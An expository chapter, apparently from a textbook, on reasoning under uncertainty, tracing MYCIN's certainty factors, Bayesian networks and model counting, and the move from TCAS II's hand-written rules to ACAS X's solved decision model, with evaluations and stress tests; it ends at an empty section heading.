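Classical planning starts from a known initial state, but a doctor usually has to infer the patient's state from symptoms that several diseases could cause. Medicine was one of the first fields in which researchers wrote programs for this kind of reasoning. They began with rules taken from experts and later moved to probabilistic models that a general solver could work on.

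### MYCIN and certainty factors

MYCIN, a Stanford expert system from the mid-1970s, recommended antibiotics for meningitis and blood infections, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules that Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and their colleagues obtained from specialists. One rule added evidence for the bacterium *Pseudomonas* if it was already a candidate and the patient had a particular kind of skin lesion.

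The specialists rarely expressed certainty. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, reports that the specialists used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". The developers therefore gave most rules a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how much the evidence should raise or lower belief in the conclusion. About 440 of the roughly 500 rules in the later version had one.

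If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors a and b, MYCIN combines them as

a + b(1 − a).

If two rules support the same conclusion with factors of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined factor is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The second rule closes half of the remaining gap to certainty, and the order of the rules does not matter. When one rule's conclusion is another rule's evidence, MYCIN multiplies the factors. It discards evidence with a factor below 0.2 as too weak.

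At first MYCIN totalled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately and subtracted the total against from the total for. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the total for to 0.999, and a single contrary rule of 0.8 then reduced the result to 0.199, just under the threshold. In about 1977 its developers changed the formula for mixed evidence to divide the difference by one minus the smaller total, which gives 0.995 in this case.

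The factors also combined how likely something was with how much it mattered. The rule about burned patients gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. A reader couldn't tell how much of the rule's factor was probability and how much was caution.

### MYCIN against the physicians

MYCIN did very well in a blinded test reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979). A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had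 written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases acceptable to a majority, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
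| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty members averaged 55.5%. MYCIN also used drugs sparingly. Like MYCIN, the hospital's doctors covered every treatable organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, six of which required at most one. In the three cases where MYCIN's treatment did not get majority approval, it chose penicillin alone and at least half of the evaluators wanted two drugs.

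MYCIN was two ratings ahead of the best specialist, but with only ten cases, these results show that it was in the same range as the specialists, and hardly that it was better. Yu and colleagues report a significant difference among the ten prescribers as a group, which the student's low score would help to produce, but no separate result for MYCIN against the faculty. They name the small number of cases as the main limitation and leave open what the program would do for patients in a working hospital.

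### Explaining away

The main objection to certainty factors concerns how people reason when several causes could produce the same effect. Suppose that diseases A and B occur independently, each with probability 0.1, and that a symptom S appears whenever a patient has at least one of them. Bayes's rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The symptom is absent only if both diseases are absent, so P(S) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. A patient with A always has the symptom, so P(A | S) = 1 × 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.53. If a test then confirms B, the symptom is no longer evidence for A, because B would have produced it anyway. The probability of A returns to 0.1, an effect researchers call explaining away.

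A rule "if S then A" raises belief in disease A when symptom S appears, but confirming disease B doesn't lower it again. Adding the rule "if B then S", which is true, would make the program chain the two rules and treat B as evidence for A. Adding "if B then not A" instead works if somebody has recorded the symptom. Otherwise, it lowers the probability of A below 0.1, even though the two diseases are unrelated.

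*The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) makes this argument with the example of a burglar alarm that earthquakes can also set off. It credits Judea Pearl, whose 1988 book made the case for probabilistic models in AI, with a detailed account of the problem. A logical rule holds regardless of how someone learned that its condition is true and what else they know, but the strength of evidence depends on both. To handle the alarm correctly, whoever writes the rules would need a separate one for every combination of observations, and the number of combinations doubles with each new yes-or-no observation. Certainty factors also count the same evidence more than once. If radio, television and newspaper reports of a disaster all come from one telephone interview, the formula still adds them up as three separate reports.

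Heckerman also worked out when the formula is correct. The likelihood ratio λ is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes's rule combines independent pieces of evidence by multiplying their ratios. If a positive certainty factor is defined as 1 − 1/λ, then a factor of 0.6 stands for a ratio of 2.5 and a factor of 0.5 for a ratio of 2. Their product is 5, and 1 − 1/5 is 0.8, the same value MYCIN's formula gives. But the two findings must be independent both among patients who have the disease and among those who don't. With more than two possible diseases, the second condition almost never holds, because the patients without the disease have a mixture of other diseases, each with its own typical findings.

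MYCIN's developers had noticed many of these limitations. In January 1976 Shortliffe wrote a memo with five alternative schemes and recommended seriously considering one that used prior probabilities. The team never implemented it, mostly because MYCIN was already performing well. They thought the flaws would have mattered more if MYCIN had needed to pick a single best diagnosis instead of treating a group of likely ones. Shortliffe and Heckerman later recommended the probabilistic alternative in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*.

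### Bayesian networks

That alternative, a Bayesian network (or belief network), has two parts:

- a graph with a node for each variable and arrows from each variable's direct influences, called its parents, with no path of arrows leading back to where it began;
- a table for each variable, giving its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.

Together these determine the probability of every complete description of the situation. For variables X₁, …, Xₙ,

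P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

In the disease example, A and B are the parents of S, and the joint distribution is P(A) × P(B) × P(S | A, B). Heckerman's alarm network has six variables. Burglary and earthquake are the parents of the alarm, the alarm is the parent of telephone calls from two neighbours, and the earthquake is the parent of a radio report. The full joint distribution of six yes-or-no variables needs 63 numbers, but the network needs only 12 because many pairs of variables have no arrow between them. For example, no arrow runs from burglary to either call, because a neighbour reacts only to the alarm.

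The person who writes the tables can specify the probability of an effect given its cause, and the solver can still compute the probability of a cause given its effects. Heckerman reports that physicians prefer to estimate how often a disease produces a symptom. This frequency is a fairly stable property of the disease, while the probability of the disease given the symptom also depends on how common that disease and the alternative diagnoses are. MYCIN's rules required judgments in the less natural direction, from symptom to disease.

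### Variable elimination and treewidth

The simplest way to answer a question is to add up every matching row of the joint distribution, but with *n* yes-or-no variables there are 2ⁿ rows. Variable elimination removes one variable at a time, using only the tables that include it.

Suppose both neighbours ring to say that they hear the alarm. The solver first eliminates the alarm variable. For each combination of burglary and earthquake, it adds the probability of both calls with the alarm sounding to the probability of both calls without it. Heckerman's illustrative numbers give this new table:

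| Burglary | Earthquake | Probability of both calls |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.0190 |
| No | Yes | 0.0768 |
| Yes | No | 0.3048 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.3078 |

Next it eliminates the earthquake by averaging over its two values, weighted by how likely each is. This leaves 0.3048 with a burglary and 0.0191 without. The solver weights these by the prior probability of a burglary, 0.0001, scales the results to add up to one, and returns about 0.0016. The calls have made a burglary sixteen times as likely, though still improbable. If the radio then reports an earthquake, the same calculation with one more table gives about 0.0006, without anyone having written a rule that an earthquake makes a burglary a less likely explanation for the calls.

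The time elimination takes depends on how large the intermediate tables get. Eliminating the alarm created a table over burglary and earthquake, and a table over twenty yes-or-no variables would have over a million rows. The treewidth of a network is the number of variables in the largest table that elimination creates, using the best possible order. It is 2 for the alarm network. Geffner (2007) notes in *AI at 50* that a tree has a treewidth of 1 and that the worst-case time is exponential in the treewidth. A solver can therefore handle a network of thousands of variables quickly if the network is close to a tree, but can take too long on a much smaller one in which every variable depends on all the others.

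No known method avoids this in general, because exact inference is NP-hard. A network can represent any logical puzzle by giving each of the puzzle's variables a probability of one half and adding variables that check whether every condition holds. The probability that all the checks succeed is above zero only if the puzzle has a solution. Multiplying this probability by 2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of variables in the puzzle, gives the number of solutions. An efficient method for exact inference would therefore solve all such puzzles and count their solutions.

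### Pathfinder: testing the methods on one body of knowledge

MYCIN's success left open whether the choice of method mattered in practice, and some researchers argued that it didn't. Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, tested this. Its first version used an improvised method. Heckerman's group later replaced that method with Bayes's rule without telling Bharat Nathwani, the pathologist who had supplied the knowledge. After a few cases he asked, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

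*An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013; first presented in 1988) reports an experiment comparing three methods of ranking possible diseases. A resident examined slides from 26 referred cases and recorded the findings. Each method then ranked the diseases using the same expert estimates, and the expert rated each result from 0 to 10 without being told which method had produced it. Heckerman dropped two cases in which the expert found the findings confusing and two of the methods gave every disease a probability of zero.

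| Method | Mean expert rating | Diagnosis matched the expert's standard, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes: findings independent given each disease | 8.52 | 17 |
| Odds-likelihood: findings also independent given the absence of each disease | 7.33 | 17 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer: the original improvised method | 0.03 | 12 |

The method with the near-zero rating used MYCIN's formula, a + b(1 − a), but with different inputs, so its rating doesn't show that MYCIN performed badly. The group entered the probability of each disease given each finding, whereas MYCIN's formula is meant to combine changes in belief. Each finding therefore counted the disease's prior probability again. Ten findings irrelevant to a disease with a prior probability of 0.1 would raise its score to 0.65 before the final scaling. A finding that ruled out a disease added zero, leaving its score unchanged.

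The odds-likelihood method is closer to what MYCIN did. The expert liked its results less than those of simple Bayes, at a significance level of 0.07, but it led to equally good diagnoses. The experiment shows that the choice of method can matter a great deal in a real system, but it provides much weaker evidence against certainty factors as MYCIN used them. Heckerman also warns against extending the results to other domains.

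None of the three methods was a full Bayesian network, since even simple Bayes ignores connections among findings within a disease. In *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, Heckerman and Nathwani (1991) compared simple Bayes with a network that included those connections, using findings a pathologist entered for 53 cases. The network's diagnosis matched the standard in 50 cases and simple Bayes's in 47, with mean ratings of 8.94 and 7.99. Heckerman and Nathwani also estimated the harm to the patient from each wrong diagnosis. The average harm was equivalent to a 16-in-a-million risk of death with the network and 340 in a million with simple Bayes. This difference depended on a few cases, and its significance level was only 0.08.

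The network needed 74,854 probabilities, but Nathwani had to supply only 13,736 of them, fewer than the 16,620 for simple Bayes. Heckerman had devised a way to group diseases for which a finding had the same probabilities, and the software filled in the rest. Building the network took about 85 hours, compared with 48 for the simple Bayes version.

Twelve cases showed a clear improvement, and the connections among findings helped in eight of them. The pathologist had observed connected findings in only three of those eight. In the other five, the network helped by making the model easier to write, because the expert had easier questions to answer. For example, he could estimate the colour of a cell's cytoplasm more accurately when the question specified the type of cell.

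Nathwani supplied Pathfinder's knowledge, rated its results and set the standard diagnoses, working from the same lists of findings as the program. The conclusion that Pathfinder was at least as accurate as its expert is therefore about how well it agreed with him. He also learned more about some findings between the two versions, which accounted for part of the improvement in two cases.

The explicit model made errors easier to trace. In one case where the network did worse, Heckerman and Nathwani found that someone had changed a probability from zero and forgotten to fill in a table that the change required. Pathfinder also kept the probability of each disease separate from the harm of each mistake, so a user with different priorities could change the harm values without changing the probabilities. The same separation is the basis for choosing actions under uncertainty.

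### Inference as counting

Inference in a Bayesian network can also be written as a problem in logic. For the two diseases, the formula says that S is true exactly when A or B is. Each disease has a weight of 0.1 if present and 0.9 if absent, and S has a weight of 1 either way. An assignment is a choice of true or false for every variable, and its weight is the product of the weights of its values. Three assignments satisfy the formula with S true:

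| A | B | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| True | False | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| False | True | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |

They add up to 0.19, which is P(S). The two with A true add up to 0.10, so the probability of A given S is 0.10 / 0.19, again about 0.53. If B is also known to be true, only the first and third rows remain, and the probability of A is 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1.

This task is called weighted model counting, where "model" has the logical sense of an assignment that makes a formula true. Networks with more complicated tables need extra variables to carry the table entries as weights, but the method is the same. A related task is to find the most probable explanation of the evidence. Geffner points out that this translates into weighted MAX-SAT, the problem of finding an assignment that minimizes the total weight of the violated conditions. In this example, A alone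 and B alone tie at 0.09 each.

### How SAT solvers work

The counting methods come from SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment satisfies a formula. SAT solvers take the formula as a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of its parts to be true. "S exactly when A or B" becomes the three clauses (not A or S), (not B or S) and (not S or A or B).

A solver alternates between guessing a variable's value and working out the consequences. It works them out mainly by unit propagation: if all but one part of a clause are false, the remaining part must be true. With S true and A false, the third clause forces B to be true. One forced value often leads to another, so a single guess may settle many variables.

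When a clause becomes false, the solver finds the guesses that caused the conflict. Suppose it has guessed that u is true, then set twenty unrelated variables, and then guessed that p is true. The formula contains the clauses (not u or not p or q), (not p or r) and (not q or not r). Unit propagation makes q and r true, which makes the last clause false. The conflict depends only on the guesses for u and p, so the solver adds a new clause, (not u or not p), and returns directly to the point just after it set u, where unit propagation now makes p false. Without this clause, a simple solver could repeat the same conflict for each of the roughly one million settings of the twenty unrelated variables.

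SAT is NP-complete, and these techniques don't change the worst case. Geffner wrote in 2013 that solvers nevertheless handled problems with thousands of variables and clauses. Trying assignments one by one doesn't scale, and neither does deriving every possible consequence without guessing. The methods that worked combine search with fast inference at each step, much as a planner combines search with a quick heuristic.

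A counter can use both techniques, but it has to account for every satisfying assignment, whereas a SAT solver can stop at the first. Counters typically do this by splitting the formula into independent parts and multiplying their totals. In 2007 Geffner described two programs built on weighted model counting, ACE and Weighted Cachet, as the best Bayesian network solvers of the time.

Planning can also use SAT. The translator fixes a number of steps and creates a variable for each fact at each point in time and for each possible action at each step. Clauses encode the initial facts, the goal, what each action requires and changes, and the rule that every other fact stays as it was. Any satisfying assignment then gives a plan. For the truck that delivers one package and returns, four steps need 49 variables. With one action allowed per step, the formula has no solution for three steps but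 has one for four, which proves that the four-action plan is the shortest.

This sharing of methods supports a stronger version of Geffner's claim about generality. A planner works on any planning problem, but clause learning helps with planning, circuit design and diagnosis, and treewidth gives the same kind of limit for SAT as for Bayesian networks. A translation alone would be weak evidence, since every problem in NP can be translated into SAT and many such translations are too large or awkward to use. Solver performance on the translated problems matters more, and Geffner could point to competitive solvers. These solvers are exact, however, so on large networks with high treewidth and no other structure to exploit, users have to settle for approximate probabilities.

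## Aircraft collision avoidance: from hand-written rules to a solved decision model

Pathfinder estimated which disease a patient had and left the decision to a doctor, but a collision avoidance system on an airliner also has to decide what to do. Once a second, it chooses whether to tell the pilots to climb, descend or carry on, without knowing exactly where the other aircraft is or what its pilot will do next. For decades, engineers wrote the rules for this choice by hand. The newer system, ACAS X, looks up the choice in a table that a solver computed from a Markov decision process.

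### How TCAS II decides

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a backup for when air traffic control and the pilots' lookout have failed to keep two aircraft apart. Regulators worldwide require the version called TCAS II on large transport aircraft. It tracks nearby aircraft by interrogating their transponders, the radios that report an aircraft's identity and altitude. It can issue a traffic advisory, which alerts the pilots to another aircraft, or a resolution advisory, which tells them how to avoid it, for example by climbing at at least 1,500 feet per minute.

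*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes how TCAS II chooses a resolution advisory. TCAS first estimates the time left by dividing the distance to the intruding aircraft by the closing speed. Two aircraft four nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots have 30 seconds left. This estimate is misleading when the aircraft converge slowly, because they can get very close while there still seems to be plenty of time. TCAS therefore uses a second estimate, which allows for the intruder accelerating towards the TCAS aircraft and drops to zero inside a set radius. A separate test compares altitudes, and the thresholds in these tests vary with altitude.

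If the intruder counts as a threat, TCAS projects what would happen if the pilots climbed and if they descended. The projection assumes that they respond after five seconds and that the intruder continues in a straight line. TCAS chooses the direction in which the two aircraft don't cross altitudes if this gives at least a minimum separation, even if crossing would give more. Otherwise, it chooses the direction with the greater separation, or down if the two are equal. It then selects the mildest sufficient advisory in that direction, such as "do not climb". If the situation gets worse, it can strengthen or reverse the advisory.

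Engineers developed this logic by simulating large numbers of encounters, studying the ones that went badly, adjusting the rules and repeating the simulation. The logic has substantially reduced the risk of collision, but by 2010 it contained many parameters that people had tuned to varying extents, and rules whose justification had been lost. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that a recent attempt to correct one part of the logic had caused unexpected effects in other parts. The next revision, version 7.1, made only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013).

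The straight-line projection also leads to unnecessary alerts. Aircraft don't fly in perfectly straight lines, so designers compensate by enlarging the region that counts as dangerous. Projecting the worst case instead produces too many alerts as well, because it treats unlikely manoeuvres as if they were likely. Holland and colleagues report that more than 80% of TCAS alerts in US recordings occurred during normal operations. About half came from a routine procedure in which two aircraft pass 500 feet apart vertically and one pilot keeps the other aircraft in sight.

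### Writing the model

Kochenderfer and colleagues, working at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), proposed that engineers should write models of aircraft, pilots and sensors and let a computer derive the collision avoidance logic. The FAA had begun formal research on a successor to TCAS in 2009, and this proposal became the basis of ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X. ACAS Xa is meant to replace TCAS on airliners, and other versions are for unmanned aircraft, small aircraft and special procedures such as landings on closely spaced parallel runways.

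Asmar and Kochenderfer (2013), in *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, describe the model behind one prototype. A state has five parts:

- the intruder's altitude relative to the system's own aircraft;
- the own aircraft's vertical speed;
- the intruder's vertical speed;
- the time until the two could come dangerously close;
- the current advisory, including how far the pilot has got in responding to it.

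The solver needs a finite set of states, so the designers divided the first four variables into steps. With 31 altitudes, 25 values for each vertical speed, 41 times and 19 advisory states, the grid has about 15 million points. The eleven actions are ten advisories and "clear of conflict", which means no advisory. The transition probabilities describe how the aircraft might accelerate up or down in the next second. In the model, pilots respond to a first advisory after five seconds and to later ones after three.

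The designers also had to state how bad each outcome is. They set the cost of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, at 1. The other main costs were small fractions of that:

| Event | Cost | Number that equals one near mid-air collision |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing an alert | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.008 | 125 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 | 111 |
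| Weakening an advisory | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The model also included a reward of one billionth for every second without an advisory, to encourage the system to end an alert once the danger had passed.

### The Bellman equation and value iteration

The best advisory now depends on what the system could still do later. Let J\*(s) be the lowest expected total cost from state *s* onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

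J\*(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σₛ′ Pr(s′ | s, a) J\*(s′) ].

Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action *a* in state *s*, and Pr(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The sum is the expected cost of everything that follows if the system keeps choosing the best action. The best action in *s* is the one that gives the minimum.

J\* appears on both sides, so a program can't simply evaluate the formula. Value iteration starts with J₀(s) = 0 for every state and puts each estimate into the right-hand side to get the next:

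Jₖ(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σₛ′ Pr(s′ | s, a) Jₖ₋₁(s′) ].

J₁ is the cost over the next second, J₂ the cost over the next two seconds, and so on. This is a form of dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by reusing the solutions of shorter ones. Kochenderfer and colleagues first tried it on a simplified encounter with 2.14 million states, and it finished within seconds on a desktop computer.

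Each added variable multiplies the size of the grid. Another variable with 25 values would expand it from 15 million points to about 375 million, so the designers left horizontal motion out of the table. The solver treats the time until danger as known and reduces it by one second every second, although in reality either aircraft could turn. During the flight, the system estimates a probability distribution over that time.

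### A threshold nobody wrote

A small example shows how the costs determine behaviour. Suppose a collision costs 1,000 and an alert costs 1. Two aircraft may be on course to collide, and the system can alert now or wait a few seconds to see whether the conflict persists, which it does with probability *p*. If it persists, the chance of collision is 0.001 with an early alert, 0.01 with a late alert and 1 with no alert.

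The solver starts with the later decision. If the conflict has disappeared, the remaining cost is 0. If it persists, alerting costs 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11, which is much better than 1,000. The solver can now compare the two choices at the earlier decision:

- alerting now costs 1 + p × 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 + p;
- waiting costs p × 11 + (1 − p) × 0 = 11p.

Alerting is better when 1 + *p* is less than 11*p*, so the system alerts when *p* exceeds 0.1. If the designers raise the penalty for an alert to 2, the two expressions become 2 + *p* and 12*p*, and the threshold moves to 2/11, or about 0.18, without anyone rewriting a rule.

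Suppose *p* is 0.15. With the original costs the system alerts, and with the higher alert cost it waits. Waiting avoids an alert in 85% of such encounters but raises the probability of a collision from 0.00015 to 0.0015. The solver can calculate both effects, but a person has to decide whether avoiding those alerts is worth the added risk. For their first demonstration, Kochenderfer and colleagues set the cost of an alert at a tenth of the cost of a conflict, and they say this choice was arbitrary.

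The computed policy also depends heavily on the model of the pilot. In the same demonstration, the system gave no advisory when the danger was greatest, with the aircraft at nearly the same altitude and only seconds from meeting. Pilots in that model always took five seconds to react, so an advisory would have added a penalty without preventing a collision. Kochenderfer and colleagues note that if the model gives pilots some chance of reacting at once, the system may alert right up to the end. An engineer who knows the model can explain the missing advisory, but a mistaken assumption about pilots would affect the policy just as easily.

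### Acting on noisy surveillance

The table gives the best action for a known state, but the system never knows the state exactly. Transponder surveillance measures distance well and direction poorly, and some aircraft report their altitude only to the nearest 100 feet. The problem is therefore a POMDP, and the system keeps a belief state *b*, which assigns a probability b(s) to each state. After action *a* and observation *o*, Bayes's rule gives the new belief:

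b′(s′) ∝ Pr(o | s′) Σₛ Pr(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum predicts where the aircraft are likely to be now, and Pr(o | s′) weights each possibility by how well it explains the new measurement. The sign ∝ means that the program then scales the results to add up to one. (In a model without probabilities, an observation can only rule states out.)

Suppose an intruder below is either levelling off or still climbing, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and doesn't change its behaviour in the next second. A new altitude report has a probability of 0.2 if the intruder is levelling off and 0.6 if it is climbing. Multiplying each behaviour's probability by that of the report gives 0.12 and 0.24. Dividing by their sum, 0.36, gives new probabilities of one third for levelling off and two thirds for climbing.

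In principle, a POMDP solver could compute the best action for every belief state. POMDPs without a step limit are undecidable, but this doesn't matter here because an encounter lasts less than a minute. The obstacle is the number of possible plans. Each plan specifies a first action and what to do after every possible observation. With three actions and ten possible observations, there are 3 one-step plans, 3¹¹ = 177,147 two-step plans and 3¹¹¹, or about 10⁵³, three-step plans. Exact solvers can discard plans that are never best, but each plan they keep needs a value for every state, and the ACAS X prototype has 15 million states.

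Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed an approximation called QMDP instead. Let Q(s, a) be the expected cost of doing *a* in *s* and choosing optimally afterwards, which is the expression inside the brackets of the Bellman equation. QMDP chooses the action with the lowest average

Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a).

In the earlier example, where an alert costs 1, suppose the conflict is certain to disappear if the intruder is levelling off and persists with probability 0.2 if it is climbing. Alerting then costs 1 if the intruder is levelling off and 1.2 if it is climbing, while waiting costs 0 and 2.2 respectively. Before the altitude report, the average cost is 1.08 for alerting and 0.88 for waiting, so the system waits. After the report, the averages are about 1.13 and 1.47, so it alerts.

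This method effectively assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. It therefore never chooses an action to gain information, and it tends to fail on problems where doing so matters. Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that it suits TCAS-style surveillance because an advisory has almost no effect on how well the system can locate the intruder.

A camera or radar with a limited field of view is a harder case. Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*, modelled the Global Hawk, a US surveillance drone, with four sensors. For the limited sensors they used approximate POMDP solvers, which plan only for a sample of belief states. They settled on SARSOP, a publicly available solver that read a standard text description of a POMDP, and used it without modification. With poorer sensors, the computed policies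 kept the risk low by having the aircraft manoeuvre somewhat more. This is close to what Geffner wanted from a solver, since a new sensor requires a new model but no new avoidance program.

### What the aircraft carries

The heavy computation takes place before the flight. On board, ACAS X represents its belief state as weighted samples. For each sample, it looks up the expected cost of every available action, interpolating between grid points, and then averages each action's costs by weight. It interpolates costs rather than advisories because "climb" and "descend" have no sensible midpoint. TCAS instead applies its rules to a single best estimate of each aircraft's position and movement.

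Before choosing the action with the lowest cost, the prototype adds "online costs" to the costs from the table. These depend on events the five variables don't record. For example, restarting an advisory within ten seconds of ending one costs an extra 0.05. Some online costs are infinite, so they act as rules. One forbids all advisories near the ground, from the point where a descending aircraft passes 900 feet until it climbs back above 1,100 feet.

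Other hand-written rules keep two equipped aircraft from manoeuvring in the same direction. Normally the first system to choose a direction sends it to the other, which must choose a compatible one. If both choose at once, the aircraft with the lower transponder address takes priority. TCAS already worked this way. Asmar and Kochenderfer report that modelling the two aircraft as joint decision-makers brought little benefit and that simpler schemes did better. The hand-written part of ACAS X is smaller than in TCAS, but it still includes some of the most important decisions.

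### Safety and alerts compared with TCAS

The standard safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without any system. Holland and colleagues estimated it by simulating millions of encounters generated from a statistical model of nine months of US radar data. The ratio was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X, a reduction of 59%. Both systems used the same transponder surveillance, so the gain came from the logic.

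They measured alerts by running both systems on more than 100,000 recorded encounters from 21 busy US terminal areas. ACAS X alerted 59% less often according to the paper's summary, but 50% less often according to its text. It gave 67% fewer alerts when aircraft passed 500 feet apart under the visual procedure. When two level aircraft approach head-on with that separation, TCAS always alerts and ACAS X does not. But ACAS X strengthened its advisories 6% more often, because it starts with the mildest one that should work and strengthens it if necessary.

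These recordings came from a programme that monitors TCAS advisories, so they probably contain few encounters in which only ACAS X would alert, which would make ACAS X look better than it is. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues) reports results from 1.5 million generated encounters in which both aircraft carried a system. The alert rate was 0.42 with ACAS X and 0.51 with TCAS, a reduction of only about 18%. The risk ratios were 0.0028 and 0.008, a reduction of 65%. ACAS X was safer in both comparisons, but how much it reduces alerts depends heavily on which encounters the analysts count. All of these results come from simulations, and some of the people who ran them also developed the system.

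### Tuning the costs

The solver finds the best policy for the given costs, but the first costs did not produce behaviour that pilots would have accepted. Holland and colleagues describe fifteen months in which analysts went through nine versions. After each one, they compared its simulated behaviour with that of TCAS, listed what was unsatisfactory, changed the costs and ran the solver again. Every version was substantially safer than TCAS. The trouble lay in how the early versions avoided collisions:

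| Measure, compared with TCAS | Early versions | Ninth version |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed advisories | Nearly five times more in the first version | About two-thirds fewer |
| Advisories to cross the intruder's altitude | 54% more in the first version | 53% fewer |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | More in the first three versions | 28% fewer |

In one encounter, the first version reversed its advisory ten times in 21 seconds. The pilots would have heard contradictory instructions, and the aircraft would still have come too close. The analysts raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. To reduce disruptive advisories, they raised the general penalty for an alert and added a new penalty that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds.

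Engineers had developed TCAS in a similar way, by reading simulation results, deciding what was wrong and making a change. ACAS X also had to match or beat TCAS on every measure, so much of what engineers had learned from the old rules survived as a standard for the new system. But with ACAS X they edited the model instead of the rules. An analyst who raised the penalty for reversals didn't have to work out which of the 15 million states should change, because the solver recomputed all of them together. ACAS X went through nine versions in fifteen months, while one revision of TCAS took six years, but those six years included formal validation, which ACAS X had yet to go through.

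The table is hard to read. Kochenderfer and colleagues acknowledged in 2010 that an engineer might not be able to understand the computed logic directly, so the safety community would have to gain confidence in the method that produced it. The developers therefore draw policy plots, which show the advisory for each combination of altitude and time with the other variables fixed. Holland and colleagues used these plots to find out why early versions performed worse than TCAS in some situations.

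Kochenderfer and colleagues also considered reinforcement learning, but thought a system that changes its behaviour during use might be unsuitable for a task that needs standardisation and certification. They acknowledged that engineers could train a policy in advance, freeze it and evaluate it like any other policy.

### Searching for failures

A system with a low average risk can still fail in particular situations. One way to look for them is formal verification, in which a program tries to prove that a property holds in every case the stated assumptions allow. Lee and colleagues mention a study of ACAS X by Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and others. Jeannin's group worked out the conditions under which an advisory keeps two aircraft safely apart and verified them with an automated theorem prover. They found that the ACAS X version they examined gave advisories that conflicted with these conditions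 in some cases. Such conflicts are unsurprising because the solver minimises an average cost, so it leaves a small risk in place if removing it would require too many alerts.

Christian von Essen and Dimitra Giannakopoulou analysed a simplified version of ACAS X using probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a system is to reach a bad state. Lee and colleagues point out that both kinds of analysis generally have to work on an approximation of the system because the real one has too many internal variables. A proof about the approximation is strong evidence about the design but weaker evidence about the software on the aircraft.

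In 2015, Lee and colleagues tested the software itself, an official prototype from the FAA. They connected it to simulated sensors, pilots and aircraft, and used a search program to control the simulation's random events. The program searched for the most probable series of events that ended in a near mid-air collision. It scored higher for more likely events and, when no near collision occurred, for bringing the aircraft closer together. With the same computing time, it found far more failures than ordinary random simulation.

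The search found near collisions in 18% of the two-aircraft encounters it analysed. It was designed to select unlucky events, so this figure does not estimate how often ACAS X fails. In one typical failure, the two aircraft crossed altitudes during the five seconds before a pilot responded. The pilot of the aircraft that was now lower then began to climb towards the other, and too little time remained for a reversal to work. Other failures involved fast turns, sudden vertical manoeuvres, or pilots who at first moved against the advisory. Most had several causes. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories. In practice, heeding those advisories would make some of these manoeuvres less likely.

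With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25% of encounters. In some of them, all three received an advisory with the same vertical speed, so they kept converging without gaining vertical separation. Aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases each of the three can receive conflicting messages from the other two. Solving the table more accurately would not have fixed this, because the fault was in the coordination between aircraft. The developers already knew about this problem, and the TCAS developers were working on the same one.

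The size of the tables is another practical concern, especially for versions with more variables. In 2018, Kyle Julian, Kochenderfer and Michael Owen trained neural networks to reproduce the table's costs while preserving the order of the advisories from best to worst. This reduced the storage by a factor of about 1,000. The solver's table is still the target, but the network only approximates it, so engineers can't assume that a result verified for the table also holds for the network.

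### Approval and the 2026 bill

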